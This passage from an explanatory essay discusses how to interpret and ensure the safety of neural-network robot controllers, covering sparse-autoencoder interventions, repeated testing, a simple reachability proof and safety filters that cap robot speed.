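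An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret too. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. The feature may be irrelevant, or other features may carry the same information.

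These experiments also showed an advantage of continuous actions. An autoencoder's copy of a model's internal activity is never perfect. In a model that outputs movements as discrete tokens, the small errors pushed actions into the wrong bins, and success fell to 0% for every layer but the last. A related model with continuous outputs still succeeded about 80% of the time. But averaging π0.5's features over the 50 steps of a chunk cut its success from 90% to 3%, even though the averaged features accounted for over 95% of the variation in the activity. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Explanations that group actions over time can lose the same information if they group too many steps together.

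If activating the "slow" neurons slows the arm, those neurons can affect its speed, but this doesn't explain why the arm moved at its original speed before the intervention.

### Tests, proofs and safety filters

Engineers have other ways to decide whether a robot is safe, most of which don't require explaining its network. The most common is repeated testing. If a robot completes 300 randomly chosen runs without a failure, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for situations like the ones tested. Grant and colleagues report that fine-tuned models succeed in over 90% of runs on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. They also report that in a version with the objects moved slightly, π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of runs and two older models failed completely.

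A proof can cover every situation within stated limits. Take the machine from the discussion of surrogates, whose distance x from its target changes by x′ = 1.1x + u and halves at every step under the policy u = −0.6x. Now let a neural network control it, and suppose the network's output, including any outside disturbance, is always within 0.1 of −0.6x. Then

x′ = 0.5x + e, where e is between −0.1 and 0.1

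If x starts between −0.2 and 0.2, the next x is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 in size, so x never leaves that range. This is a simple case of *reachability analysis*, which calculates a set containing every state the system can reach. The proof requires an upper limit on the network's error. It also requires equations for the machine, which makes it very hard to apply to a robot that acts on camera images of a cluttered kitchen.

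A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out, and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe one. For example, a mobile robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared and is 0.25 metres from a wall can stop in time from a speed of √(2 × 2 × 0.25) = 1 metre per second, ignoring delays. If the policy outputs 1.5, the filter reduces it to 1.0. Continuous actions suit this method because the filter can lower the speed exactly to the limit, whereas a robot limited to speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 would have to drop to 0.5. When the filter changes the speed, it alone explains the final value, as with the safety rules on an insulin pump.

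Buurmeijer and colleagues found that a simple correction of this kind worked well for keeping an object above or below a set height. The lower limit needed a margin of 4 cm, because the arm couldn't rise fast enough in a single step. Drawing 100 candidate chunks and picking the one that best respected the limit succeeded less than 10% of the time and made the model take nearly seven times as long.

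### Trust without an explanation

These methods support the argument that people can trust a robot without knowing how its network works. A filter that keeps the robot slow enough to stop before it hits a wall prevents the collision regardless of why the network output a higher speed, whereas an explanation of that output would not prevent it.

The main reply is that a guarantee covers only the rules someone has been able to write as formulas. This is easy for a limit on speed or height but hard for "don't put a fork in the blender", because the filter would first have to recognise the fork, probably with another neural network that has no guarantee of its own. The filter for the wall has a milder version of this problem, because its sensor may miss a glass door. A robot can also respect every limit and still fail at its task, and an engineer needs to know why it failed to fix it.

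For speed, force and distance, the guarantee seems a better basis for trust than any explanation described here. For choosing the right object or grip, neither approach offers a guarantee yet, but steering the network worked better in the tests on the mug, the blender and the oven. Engineers can also use tests and filters to answer some of the questions that people rated most important. Someone who asks what the robot will do if it drops a plate may learn more from a record of a hundred dropped plates than from an explanation of the network.
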